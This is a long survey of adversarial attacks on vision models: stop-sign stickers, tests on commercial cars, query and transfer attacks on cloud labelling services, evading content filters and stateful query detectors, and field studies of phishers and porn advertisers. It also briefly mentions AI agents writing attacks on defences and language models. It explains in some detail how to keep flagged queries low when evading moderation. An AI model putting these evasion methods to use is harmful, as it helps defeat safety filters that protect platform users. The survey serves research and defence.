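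The same calculation helps an attacker who uploads images to a website, because if T includes several image sizes and compression levels, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which ones the site uses. Athalye's team also used the method to get past defences that randomly alter each input before classifying it.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to road signs. They confined the changes to the sign itself because an attacker cannot control what stands behind it. Their calculation used real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, along with simulated variations, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

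In one version, they covered the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign. In another, they stuck black and white rectangles on a real sign, hoping people would take them for graffiti. They photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the signs from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour.

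A network trained on American signs classified the sign with the rectangles as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from the drive. The poster succeeded every time in both tests, and stickers spelling "love" and "hate" succeeded from 67% of positions. The network made no mistakes in the drive past an unaltered sign. Against a second network, trained mainly on German signs, a set of rectangles succeeded from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

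But the researchers had cropped the sign out of every picture by hand before the network classified it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that a car has to find the sign first. They ran YOLO and another widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

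Several things probably make a detector harder to mislead. It rarely draws its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern keeps shifting within the area it classifies. It can also use the sign's surroundings, and it works with more detail. Eykholt's networks received a sign as 32 × 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 × 64. When Eykholt and colleagues later replaced their careful crops with partly random ones, one network still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the other in all cases. Inaccurate boxes alone therefore don't explain why the detectors were harder to mislead.

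Three of the four sceptics then fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed a single pattern from videos taken by a camera approaching several stop signs. When they digitally added the pattern to new videos, Faster R-CNN missed the sign or labelled it as something else, such as a kite. They also printed three such patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third and most extreme pattern worked better, although the team thought the sign's poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped.

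By the following summer there was stronger evidence. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), two rectangular stickers made a later version of YOLO miss a stop sign in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. A poster over the whole sign raised those figures to 85.6% and 72.5%. Less than a year earlier, in October 2017, Lu and colleagues had written that there was no evidence of any physical pattern that could fool a detector, though they did not claim that one was impossible.

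### Why the changes became visible

The patterns that worked on road signs from a moving car were stickers and posters that anyone could see. Researchers call a visible, localised pattern like this an adversarial patch. Neither side in this dispute showed small noise working on a road sign.

Lu's team found that a tiny alteration to a single picture was enough to make the detector miss a stop sign. A pattern that had to work throughout a video needed large changes to the sign, and a printed one needed even larger changes. The researchers added a penalty for departing from the look of a normal stop sign, which altered the pattern but did not make it small.

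Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency. Their flat images only had to survive modest rotation, rescaling and changes of brightness, and the average colour difference per pixel was 0.000056 on their scale. Their simulated solid objects had to work from any side, and the difference was 0.0059, about a hundred times as much. Even so, the attack succeeded less often on the solid objects, in 83% of views compared with 96% for the flat images. The researchers describe many of their altered images as imperceptible and others as noticeably changed.

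An attacker who knows the exact view can use thousands of fine details, each of which changes the model's output a little. Many of these details blur at a greater distance, or help the attack from one angle and hurt it from another. When the view varies, the attacker has to rely on the few that work in every view and make them stronger. Eykholt and colleagues also note that a change too faint for the camera's sensor to register cannot affect the model.

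Drivers may ignore a few rectangles on a stop sign, as they ignore real graffiti, but an attack that relies on people ignoring visible marks is no longer a small-noise attack.

### Tests on commercial cars

In all these experiments, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or downloaded. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on cars that people can buy in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from leading brands in the United States, all from model years 2023 or 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models (from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai) without revealing which four they tested.

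Wang's team chose three sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They were the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, an attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and FTE, a 2022 attack that had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its inventors' own test. None of the original researchers had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better when tested against the models they were designed for.

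Since the manufacturers keep their systems secret, these had to be transfer attacks. The researchers computed each pattern on two surrogates, a version of YOLO and a version of Faster R-CNN. They put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon light. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, each tested three times. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

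The car displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One used the sticker method from 2017, which had carried over to other models only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. FTE, which had the best reported transfer rate of the three (89.8%), failed on all four cars.

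These results show that a published attack can work reliably on a car in ordinary use, but that an attacker has no good way to know in advance which attack will work on which car. The attacker could buy or rent the target car model and test patterns on it, as the researchers did, but many other models will also pass a sign on a public road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is rather generous, because it assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

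All these stickers were plainly visible, so the attacker in this test had more freedom than small noise would allow. An attacker restricted to invisible changes would be unlikely to have done better.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was out of view. To investigate, they parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they reached the place where it had been. They then began to display it if it was a speed limit, and cleared it otherwise.

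Because of this memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, since one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack only has to work once to make the car register a false sign.

In a hypothetical example, a car examines 30 frames, and the result in each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of hiding it in all 30. An attack that produces a false sign in only 10% of frames has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real frames are not independent, because two frames a fraction of a second apart show almost the same view, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. This makes it easier to hide a sign in every frame and harder to fake one in at least one frame. If all 30 frames always gave the same result, the hiding attack would have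 a 90% chance of success and the faking attack a 10% chance.

Most earlier papers reported the share of frames in which an attack worked, as *Seeing isn't Believing* did, and this average conceals the difference. Wang and colleagues proposed a formula that takes the memory into account. They divide the distance d over which a car can normally detect a sign into n stretches and measure the share of frames f in which the attack hides the sign in each stretch. They then estimate the chance of hiding it throughout as

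f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, with k = d / (n · v · t)

where v is the car's speed and t is how long the car must see a sign in order to remember it. For a false sign, they calculate the chance that it fails to appear in every stretch and subtract that from 1.

They applied the formula to physical tests in which the attacker knew the detector's weights:

| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach |
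|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

With the stickers, the loss came at close range. They hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Lu's team had been right in 2017 that a pattern tends to work over only part of an approach, although researchers had since widened the range considerably.

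The formula favours an attacker who wants a car to see a false sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* also includes such an attack, with an estimated success rate of 87.6% when the attacker knows the weights and 64.2% when the pattern has to transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a sign. Wang's team did not try false signs on the four commercial cars, so the false-sign rates remain estimates. The attacker could also put up an ordinary copy of a real sign, which needs no computation.

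The estimates depend heavily on t, the time a car must see a sign to remember it, which Wang and colleagues could only narrow down to a range. They found that one second was enough, but a much shorter view might be enough too. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames everywhere along a 30-metre approach at 30 mph. The formula puts the attack's chance of success at 79% if the car needs a full second to remember the sign, and below 1% if it needs a twentieth of a second. They averaged over this whole range. The formula also multiplies the probabilities for each stretch of the approach, which assumes that the stretches are independent.

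Memory cannot be the only reason the attacks failed on the commercial cars. One of the two cars that recognise stop signs had no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, while the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. Unknown differences between the surrogates and the commercial systems probably explain much of the failure, as they do in other transfer attacks.

The test may understate the danger because it counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. On a dry road, a car at 30 mph needs about 30 metres to stop gently and about 11 metres to stop as hard as it can. If it first registers the sign at 15 metres, it has to brake hard, and at 10 metres it can no longer stop in time. An attack that only delays recognition could still cause an accident, at least in a car that brakes for signs by itself and has no attentive driver.

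### Interfering with the camera or the light

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a sticker with a pattern of dots on the lens. The paper points out that attacks on objects require the attacker to modify every object and are obvious to anyone who inspects one. The sticker avoids both problems, and its dots are inconspicuous to someone looking through the camera. But the attacker has to reach the victim's camera, and a person who can do that could also cover or smear the lens.

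An attacker who projects light doesn't have to touch anything. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described an attack on stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing the views from two lenses set slightly apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. Regular stripes can disrupt this comparison because the software may match a stripe in one view with its neighbour in the other. Suppose a car 12 metres ahead should shift by 10 pixels, and stripes on its back repeat every 5 pixels. If the software is off by one stripe, it measures a shift of 15 pixels and places the car 8 metres away.

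Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and report that a small, well-placed pattern can cause the error.

The pattern is plainly visible, and it exploits the way stereo cameras measure distance rather than a model's sensitivity to tiny changes, so this is not a small-noise attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says that such errors can also happen naturally, and regularly spaced objects such as the bars of a fence can cause them. Her team therefore treats the problem as one of safety as well as security, and has changed both the algorithms and the AI models to handle repeated patterns differently.

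## Computing the noise without access to the model

Companies that run content filters and image-recognition services usually keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker has to find the noise either by sending trial images to the service (a query attack) or by computing it on a different model (a transfer attack). Researchers have made both approaches work against commercial services, but trial images cost money and can expose the attacker, and noise from a different model often fails.

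### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns a score for every label, an attacker could raise one pixel value slightly, send the image, lower the same value, send the image again and compare the scores. Inception v3, the network that Kurakin's team attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each. Measuring the whole gradient this way would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient at every step.

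Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed all the values at once. They added a faint random pattern to the image, then subtracted the same pattern, and compared the two scores. After doing this with n patterns, they estimated the gradient as

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

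Here uᵢ is a random pattern, σ its strength, and P(y | x) the model's score for the attacker's chosen wrong label y on image x. If adding a pattern gives a score of 0.304 and subtracting it gives 0.298, the pattern enters the sum with a weight proportional to 0.006. If another pattern gives 0.300 and 0.302, it enters with its signs reversed and a third of the weight. The sum only roughly approximates the true gradient, but the attack takes many small steps, and later steps can correct earlier errors. The researchers used 50 queries for each estimate.

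*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that does not need the estimate. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds or subtracts a small change along it, using the scores as a guide. The program has fewer than 20 lines, and the researchers used it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service.

### When the service hides its scores

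Ilyas and colleagues also attacked models that reveal only the top label and its score. Such a model returns no score for "dog" when shown an unaltered picture of skiers, so the attack starts with a picture of a dog. It then alternates between blending in the skiers and adjusting the noise to keep "dog" as the top label, until the picture looks like the skiers.

They used this method on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. The service returned a varying number of labels for each picture, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of labels. They altered a picture of skiers so that Google's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%, though the picture still showed the skiers. This was the first attack to make the service give a label chosen in advance. The noise could change each pixel value by up to about 25/255, more than three times the common limit of 8/255,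 so a careful viewer might well have noticed it.

If the service gives no scores, the attacker can make a substitute for them. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to each trial image many times and counted how often the label they wanted stayed in the results. A label that stays more often probably takes a larger change to the image to remove.

The table shows how much each restriction raised the cost of attacking Inception v3. The noise budget was about 13/255, and the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. The last column applies a price the researchers quote from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

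| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

At one query per second, the median attack would take about three hours if the attacker sees all the scores and a month if they see only the top label.

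Later methods made label-only attacks possible with far fewer queries, at least for attackers who will accept any wrong label. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the procedure that most of them share. The attacker picks a pattern of noise and searches for the lowest strength at which the label changes. If it changes at a strength of 64, the attacker tries 32, then 16 if the label still changes or 48 if it doesn't, and continues narrowing the range. The attacker then alters the pattern slightly and, if the new version works at a lower strength, keeps it and repeats the process.

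RayS, an efficient attack of this kind, raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does. It improves the pattern by reversing the signs within one rectangle at a time. Against a standard ImageNet network, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to bring the noise within a budget of 8/255. The original Boundary Attack of 2017 needed over 100,000 queries to find small noise reliably.

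Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tried to improve the starting point by building the first pattern from the picture's own coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. They also try to keep the pattern's regions intact during the search. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when the attacker can make few queries, and also tested the method on commercial services.

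### Borrowing another model

A transfer attack needs no trial images, because the attacker can compute the noise entirely on a surrogate. It can work because models trained for the same task learn to respond to many of the same patterns, so noise that follows the surrogate's gradient also partly follows the target's. The rest of the noise depends on peculiarities of the surrogate and has little effect on other models.

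An attacker can reduce this waste by using several surrogates together, called an ensemble. Suppose brightening one part of a picture raises the loss by 3 on one model but lowers it by 1 on each of two others, while darkening another part raises the loss by 1 on all three. An attacker with only the first model would brighten, but one who averages over all three would darken, because darkening raises the average loss by 1 and brightening by only 0.33. A change that works on three models is more likely to work on a fourth. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists ensembles as one of six families of transfer attack. Another family varies the image before each gradient calculation, so that the noise depends less on exact pixel positions. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a way to use more surrogates without more computation,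 and reports better results than an ordinary ensemble on Google's and Baidu's services.

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. An attacker who only wants a mistake can use any of the 999 wrong labels in a 1,000-label model, but one who wants "lobster" has to push the image into the region that the target model assigns to lobsters, which may not be where the surrogate places it. In an earlier attack that Ilyas and colleagues cite, an ensemble produced the chosen label on Clarifai's service 18% of the time. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested transfer from older networks to three newer ones based on transformers. With two of its surrogates, a basic attack produced the chosen label in fewer than 3% of cases on average, and the paper's improvement raised this to between 7% and 10%.

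An attacker can also combine surrogates with a few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates against Google Cloud Vision with a noise budget of 12/255. The attack changed the top label for 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture.

That test counted any change of top label as a success, which is lenient for a service that returns overlapping labels. In the attack on the skiers, Google's list had "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. If noise on a photograph of a dog swapped those two labels, the swap would count as a success, although the service would still have recognised the dog.

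### A large test of commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tried to count errors more sensibly when they tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and the services of Baidu and Alibaba. For each of ten kinds of object, they listed by hand the labels they would accept from each service. They counted an error only if none of these appeared with enough confidence.

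The researchers applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method to the same 200 pictures, producing 36,000 altered images. Most of the surrogates were versions of ResNet, a common type of network, adapted or trained with a few thousand photographs. The researchers chose a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), admitted that people could see mild noise at that level, and called the experiment a "stress test".

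The first two columns of figures in this table are averages over all the ResNet combinations. The last column comes from a separate experiment with random noise.

| Service | No acceptable label | Surrogate's wrong label appeared | No acceptable label, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

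For the last column, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every value by the full budget, trying new patterns until one misled a surrogate or they reached 1,000 attempts. This crude noise did more damage than many of the computed attacks. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of those attacks deliberately used much weaker noise. But it suggests that at such a large budget, part of the damage comes from spoiling the picture. Mao and colleagues conclude that the total amount of change matters more for transfer than the largest change to any one value.

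They also found that the one-step method transferred better than the repeated one, probably because repeated steps fit the noise too closely to the surrogate. Kurakin's team had also found that the one-step method did better with printed photographs. No type of network was clearly the best surrogate. Noise computed on surrogates first trained on a large public dataset was slightly less likely to cause a mistake of any kind but slightly more likely to produce a particular label, so the researchers doubt that one measure of similarity between models can predict both.

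The averages describe an attacker who picks a method at random. A more careful attacker would choose the one-step method and a picture that is already hard to classify, since those transferred better. With a 7% chance per picture, an attacker would need to try about 14 different pictures on average for one success. That is a small obstacle if failures have no consequences, but a content filter might flag the 13 failed attempts.

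### Newer measurements

Two papers published in 2025 report much higher rates. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, an attack from 2018 changed the top label in 55.4% of cases on average across three commercial services. The paper's improved version raised the average to 63.7%, and its strongest combination reached 87.6%, or 71.9% by a stricter measure based on the top five labels. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* reports success rates of 76–86% on Baidu's service and 74–80% on Alibaba's, using pictures that had been correctly classified before the attack.

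Many of these tests are small. The 76–86% comes from 50 pictures, so the gap between the best attack (86%) and the next best (78%) is four pictures. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures on Baidu's service. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which added a limited number of queries to a transfer attack, succeeded on 92% of 50 pictures.

The services also make many mistakes without any attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that four Chinese services averaged only 60% accuracy on unaltered pictures. An attack from 2023 reduced this to 23%, and the paper's own method reduced it further. The 77% error rate under the 2023 attack overstates the attack's effect, because the services already mislabelled 40% of the pictures without it.

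The researchers used different pictures, attacks and definitions of success, so the rise since 2022 does not show that the services have become weaker. The results show that transfer attacks on commercial image classifiers are practical for someone who can choose among pictures and will accept any wrong label. But these are general labelling services, and few people would gain anything by making them mislabel a picture of a lobster. Attackers have more to gain from fooling a filter that blocks forbidden content, but its operator may penalize failed attempts.

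### What a failed query costs

A deployed filter is harder to query than a laboratory model. The platform may limit how often a user can upload, and may reveal only whether a post stayed up. It may also shrink or compress the picture, which removes some of the small differences the attacker wants to measure.

Even saving a trial image can remove the small random changes an attacker makes to it. In laboratory tests, Ilyas and colleagues used random patterns with a typical strength of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store. Rounding to whole steps would erase about 95% of those changes. An attacker can use stronger patterns, but then learns less about the effect of very small changes. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that, for this reason, many published attacks would need substantial changes to work on a real system.

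Their main objection is that researchers usually count all queries equally. If someone uploads a harmless picture, nothing happens. If the filter flags the picture, the platform may restrict or close the account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the small cost of any query, and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. From the rules that Facebook and Twitter published, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one.

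Label-only attacks produce many flagged queries because they search near the point where the label changes, and about half of the trial images fall on the wrong side. In tests of five such attacks, 50% to 84% of queries got the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

If an attack takes 10,000 queries, the filter flags half of them, and the platform closes an account after five flags, the attack would use up 1,000 accounts for a single picture. RayS took 328 queries, of which the filter would flag 244, so under the same rule it would still use up 49 accounts.

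Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to trigger fewer flags. Suppose there are 1,000 possible strengths of noise, and the attacker wants the weakest that gets past the filter. Halving the range each time takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. The attacker could instead start with strong noise that the filter accepts and weaken it one step at a time. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Searching in large steps and then in small ones takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

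They tested the redesigned RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another detector had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. The original attack needed 225 queries to bring the median noise down to 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The new version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The researchers assume, based on Meta's rules at the time, that an account could take seven flags. The attacker would then need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the new one. Under those rules, the seventh violation led only to a one-day restriction, so a patient attacker might manage with fewer accounts.

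Needing a dozen accounts would not stop a determined attacker. But the noise was four times the common budget and people could see it, so this was not a small-noise attack. It could still suit an attacker who only needs the picture to remain recognisable. The commercial service also had no penalty for flagged pictures, because its customers send it such pictures to be checked. An attacker who knew that a platform used this detector could practise on the service without risking an account on the platform.

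*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) extended this work with attacks that balance the two kinds of cost, partly by choosing trial images that the filter is less likely to flag. An attacker who computes the noise on a surrogate doesn't risk being flagged until the finished image goes to the filter. But training the surrogate on the filter's own answers would again require submitting images that get flagged.

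### Comparing a user's queries

A service can also look for signs that an attacker is searching for the noise, since this usually involves sending many nearly identical images. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that makes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of earlier queries. To make the fingerprint, the defence rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes, then computes codes for many overlapping groups of pixels and keeps 50 of the codes. If two images share enough codes, the service refuses to classify the second. In the original tests, Blacklight often detected an attack after a handful of queries.

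Some earlier defences compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could get around them by opening more accounts. Blacklight compares queries from all users. It clears its records about once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a way around Blacklight and three similar defences. These defences refuse queries when two images are too similar, so the attacker first sends queries to learn from the refusals how different the images have to be. The attacker then chooses trial images that differ just enough to get an answer while still helping the search. The team adapted six existing attacks to work this way. Against each of the four defences, the best adapted attack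 raised the success rate from close to zero to almost 100% on several sets of images. The attacks still succeeded when the team changed the defences.

This result undermines the claim that comparing queries stops a skilled attacker, though the defence may still stop people who use standard attack software unchanged. Attacks that need few queries also give the defence less to compare, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. If an attacker uses only surrogates and sends one finished image, the defence has no earlier query to compare it with.

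### Open models and automated attacks

All these obstacles depend on the weights being secret. A growing number of developers publish their weights, and anyone can use these open-weight models as surrogates. If a company builds its filter on an open-weight model without changing it, the attacker has an exact copy and can test images on it without sending queries, opening accounts or being flagged. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues could run the detector that had screened LAION, a large open collection of images, on their own computers. Further training would make the company's version differ from the public one, but the public model would probably still be a better surrogate than an unrelated network. The attacker also has to find out which model the company uses.

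AI systems that write attack programs may reduce the skill an attacker needs. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can, on their own, write working attacks on published defences against altered images, and scores them on how often the attacks succeed. The paper describes this task as hard but manageable for the models of the time, and as easier than breaking traditional security systems. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on open-weight language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

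AI systems that can design and test new attacks could also make it cheaper to vary an attack so that software does not recognise it. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos had expected such variation to be expensive for criminals. These systems would help most where the attacker already has the weights or a good surrogate, because the main remaining obstacle is skill. Even a well-written attack program has to get its information from queries or a surrogate if the model is secret and sits behind a filter that closes accounts.

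## What attackers of deployed systems have been observed to do

Criminals have attacked machine-learning filters for years, and some of their work can still be found in company logs and on public websites. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading cybersecurity company whether it came across adversarial examples, and searched its phishing detector's logs for them.

### Pages that confused a phishing detector

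The detector examines web pages as images. Several classifiers each do one job, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, and the system combines their results into a score. It automatically blocks or allows pages whose scores are clearly high or low, and sends the rest to a human analyst.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. The researchers limited their search to imitations of the 40 websites that phishers copied most. Two of them looked through screenshots of about 4,600 uncertain pages before they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The rest had produced uncertain results because they differed greatly from the detector's training data, for example by showing a new logo.

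| What the phisher had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the page or logo | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording, as in "Passwrd" | 6 |
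| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, an average of about one and a half tricks per page. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of them requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers probably did not compute their changes. They admit that they cannot prove this, because a lucky guess and a calculation can produce the same image, and only the attacker knows which was used. Their conclusion therefore rests partly on incentives, since a phisher who can get past the detector by blurring a logo has little reason to try anything that takes more effort.

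### What the phishing sample could not contain

The sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it could not have included the most successful attacks. If computed noise had caused the detector to classify a phishing page as legitimate with high confidence, the system would have allowed the page and no analyst would have seen it. This is an inference from how the researchers drew the sample, not one of their findings.

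But if such attacks had been common, some would probably have only partly worked and ended up among the pages the detector was uncertain about. Phishers would have had trouble perfecting the noise, because they could learn the detector's verdict only by subscribing to the product, loading the page and waiting to see whether the company blocked it.

As a rule of thumb, when n cases contain no hits, the true share is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 4,600 pages, that limit is 0.065%, or about six of the 9,174. The rule assumes that the pages were a fair sample and that the researchers would have recognised a noise attack. They were judging by eye, and a page with invisible noise would have looked like an ordinary copy of a company's website. The detector's doubt might have puzzled them, since nothing visible would have explained it, but they could also have put it down to a mistake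 by the model.

### Advertisements that got onto social media

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) avoid the first of these problems in *Stealthy Porn* by studying pictures that criminals had managed to post. They collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo between March and August 2018, looking for pornographic pictures that advertised apps, websites and other products. Both sites ban such pictures, so advertisers have to disguise them.

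The researchers' software selected images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept an image only if at least one of them had missed it. This left 4,353 images, and all four detectors had missed 35.6% of them. Many images combined several disguises.

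| Disguise | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covered part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotated it | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurred it | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed its colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added a texture, such as brick | 132 | 3.0% |
| Made it semi-transparent and overlaid it | 46 | 1.0% |

Noise was the most common disguise, but it was random and visible to anyone. The advertisers' customers did not mind it as long as they could make out the picture.

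To find out why these disguises worked, the researchers applied some of them to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and tested the results on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Their weakest noise had a variance of 0.083. If they measured pixel values from 0 to 1, as the usual software does, the typical change was about 73 of 255 steps, or nine times the common small-noise limit of 8. Even this noise made the detectors much less reliable, and stronger noise added little. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees also helped to hide it, but rotating it by 90 degrees did not. An advertiser could find out which changes work by trying a few effects in a photo editor.

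The researchers also looked for images altered with small computed noise. They searched the images they had found for clean-looking ones that had escaped all four detectors, and found none. To check that their software had not missed such images, they altered 200 pictures with noise computed so that Yahoo's detector classified every one as harmless. Their software still flagged 196 of them.

This is better evidence than the phishing logs, because the search started with pictures found online rather than ones a detector had classified with low confidence. But the search required an image to evade all four detectors, so it could have missed an attack tailored to one of them. Noise that transfers poorly might fool Baidu's detector and still fail against the other three, and an advertiser on Baidu's forum has no need to fool Google's.

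The advertisers' use of accounts helps to explain why they might not have used small-noise attacks. In the largest campaign, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 images, or about one image per account, and 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture. For a similar commercial detector, Debenedetti's team estimated that a query attack would use up 12 to 25 accounts per picture. That might be worthwhile for an advertiser who could post the finished picture many times, and 251 users did post one of the pictures 4,171 times between them. But a noisy or rotated picture could be reused just as often and takes almost no effort to make.

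Yuan, Tang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply outside China, because China's strict censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. In a smaller check of 80,000 images on Twitter, they found six disguised advertisements.

### Facebook's four layers of defence

A spammer on a large platform usually has to get past more than a classifier that looks at pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam:

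1. Automation. Facebook tries to detect bots and scripts, whatever they are posting.
2. Access. It checks whether the user obtained permission to post legitimately, which helps it catch fake and stolen accounts.
3. Activity. It looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. Application. It examines the post itself for banned content, such as nudity or hate speech.

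Small noise helps an attacker only against the image classifiers in the fourth layer. The first layer also makes the noise harder to compute, because it stops users who send many trial images in a short time. The layers share information, so the system may allow fewer actions from an account that has looked slightly suspicious.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of defense blocked them. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, require a test that is hard for a program to pass, or do nothing for a while, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A query attack becomes unreliable if the responses change for reasons unrelated to the images.

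These obstacles matter most to spammers, who need to post in bulk. Someone with a genuine account who wants to post one intimate picture of a former partner does not look automated and may behave like any other user. They mainly have to get past the fourth layer, where most violations come from real users acting on a small scale. Small noise might help them, but they have few chances to test it. Facebook's description gives no figures for how much each layer stops, so we cannot tell how often an attacker reaches the classifier.

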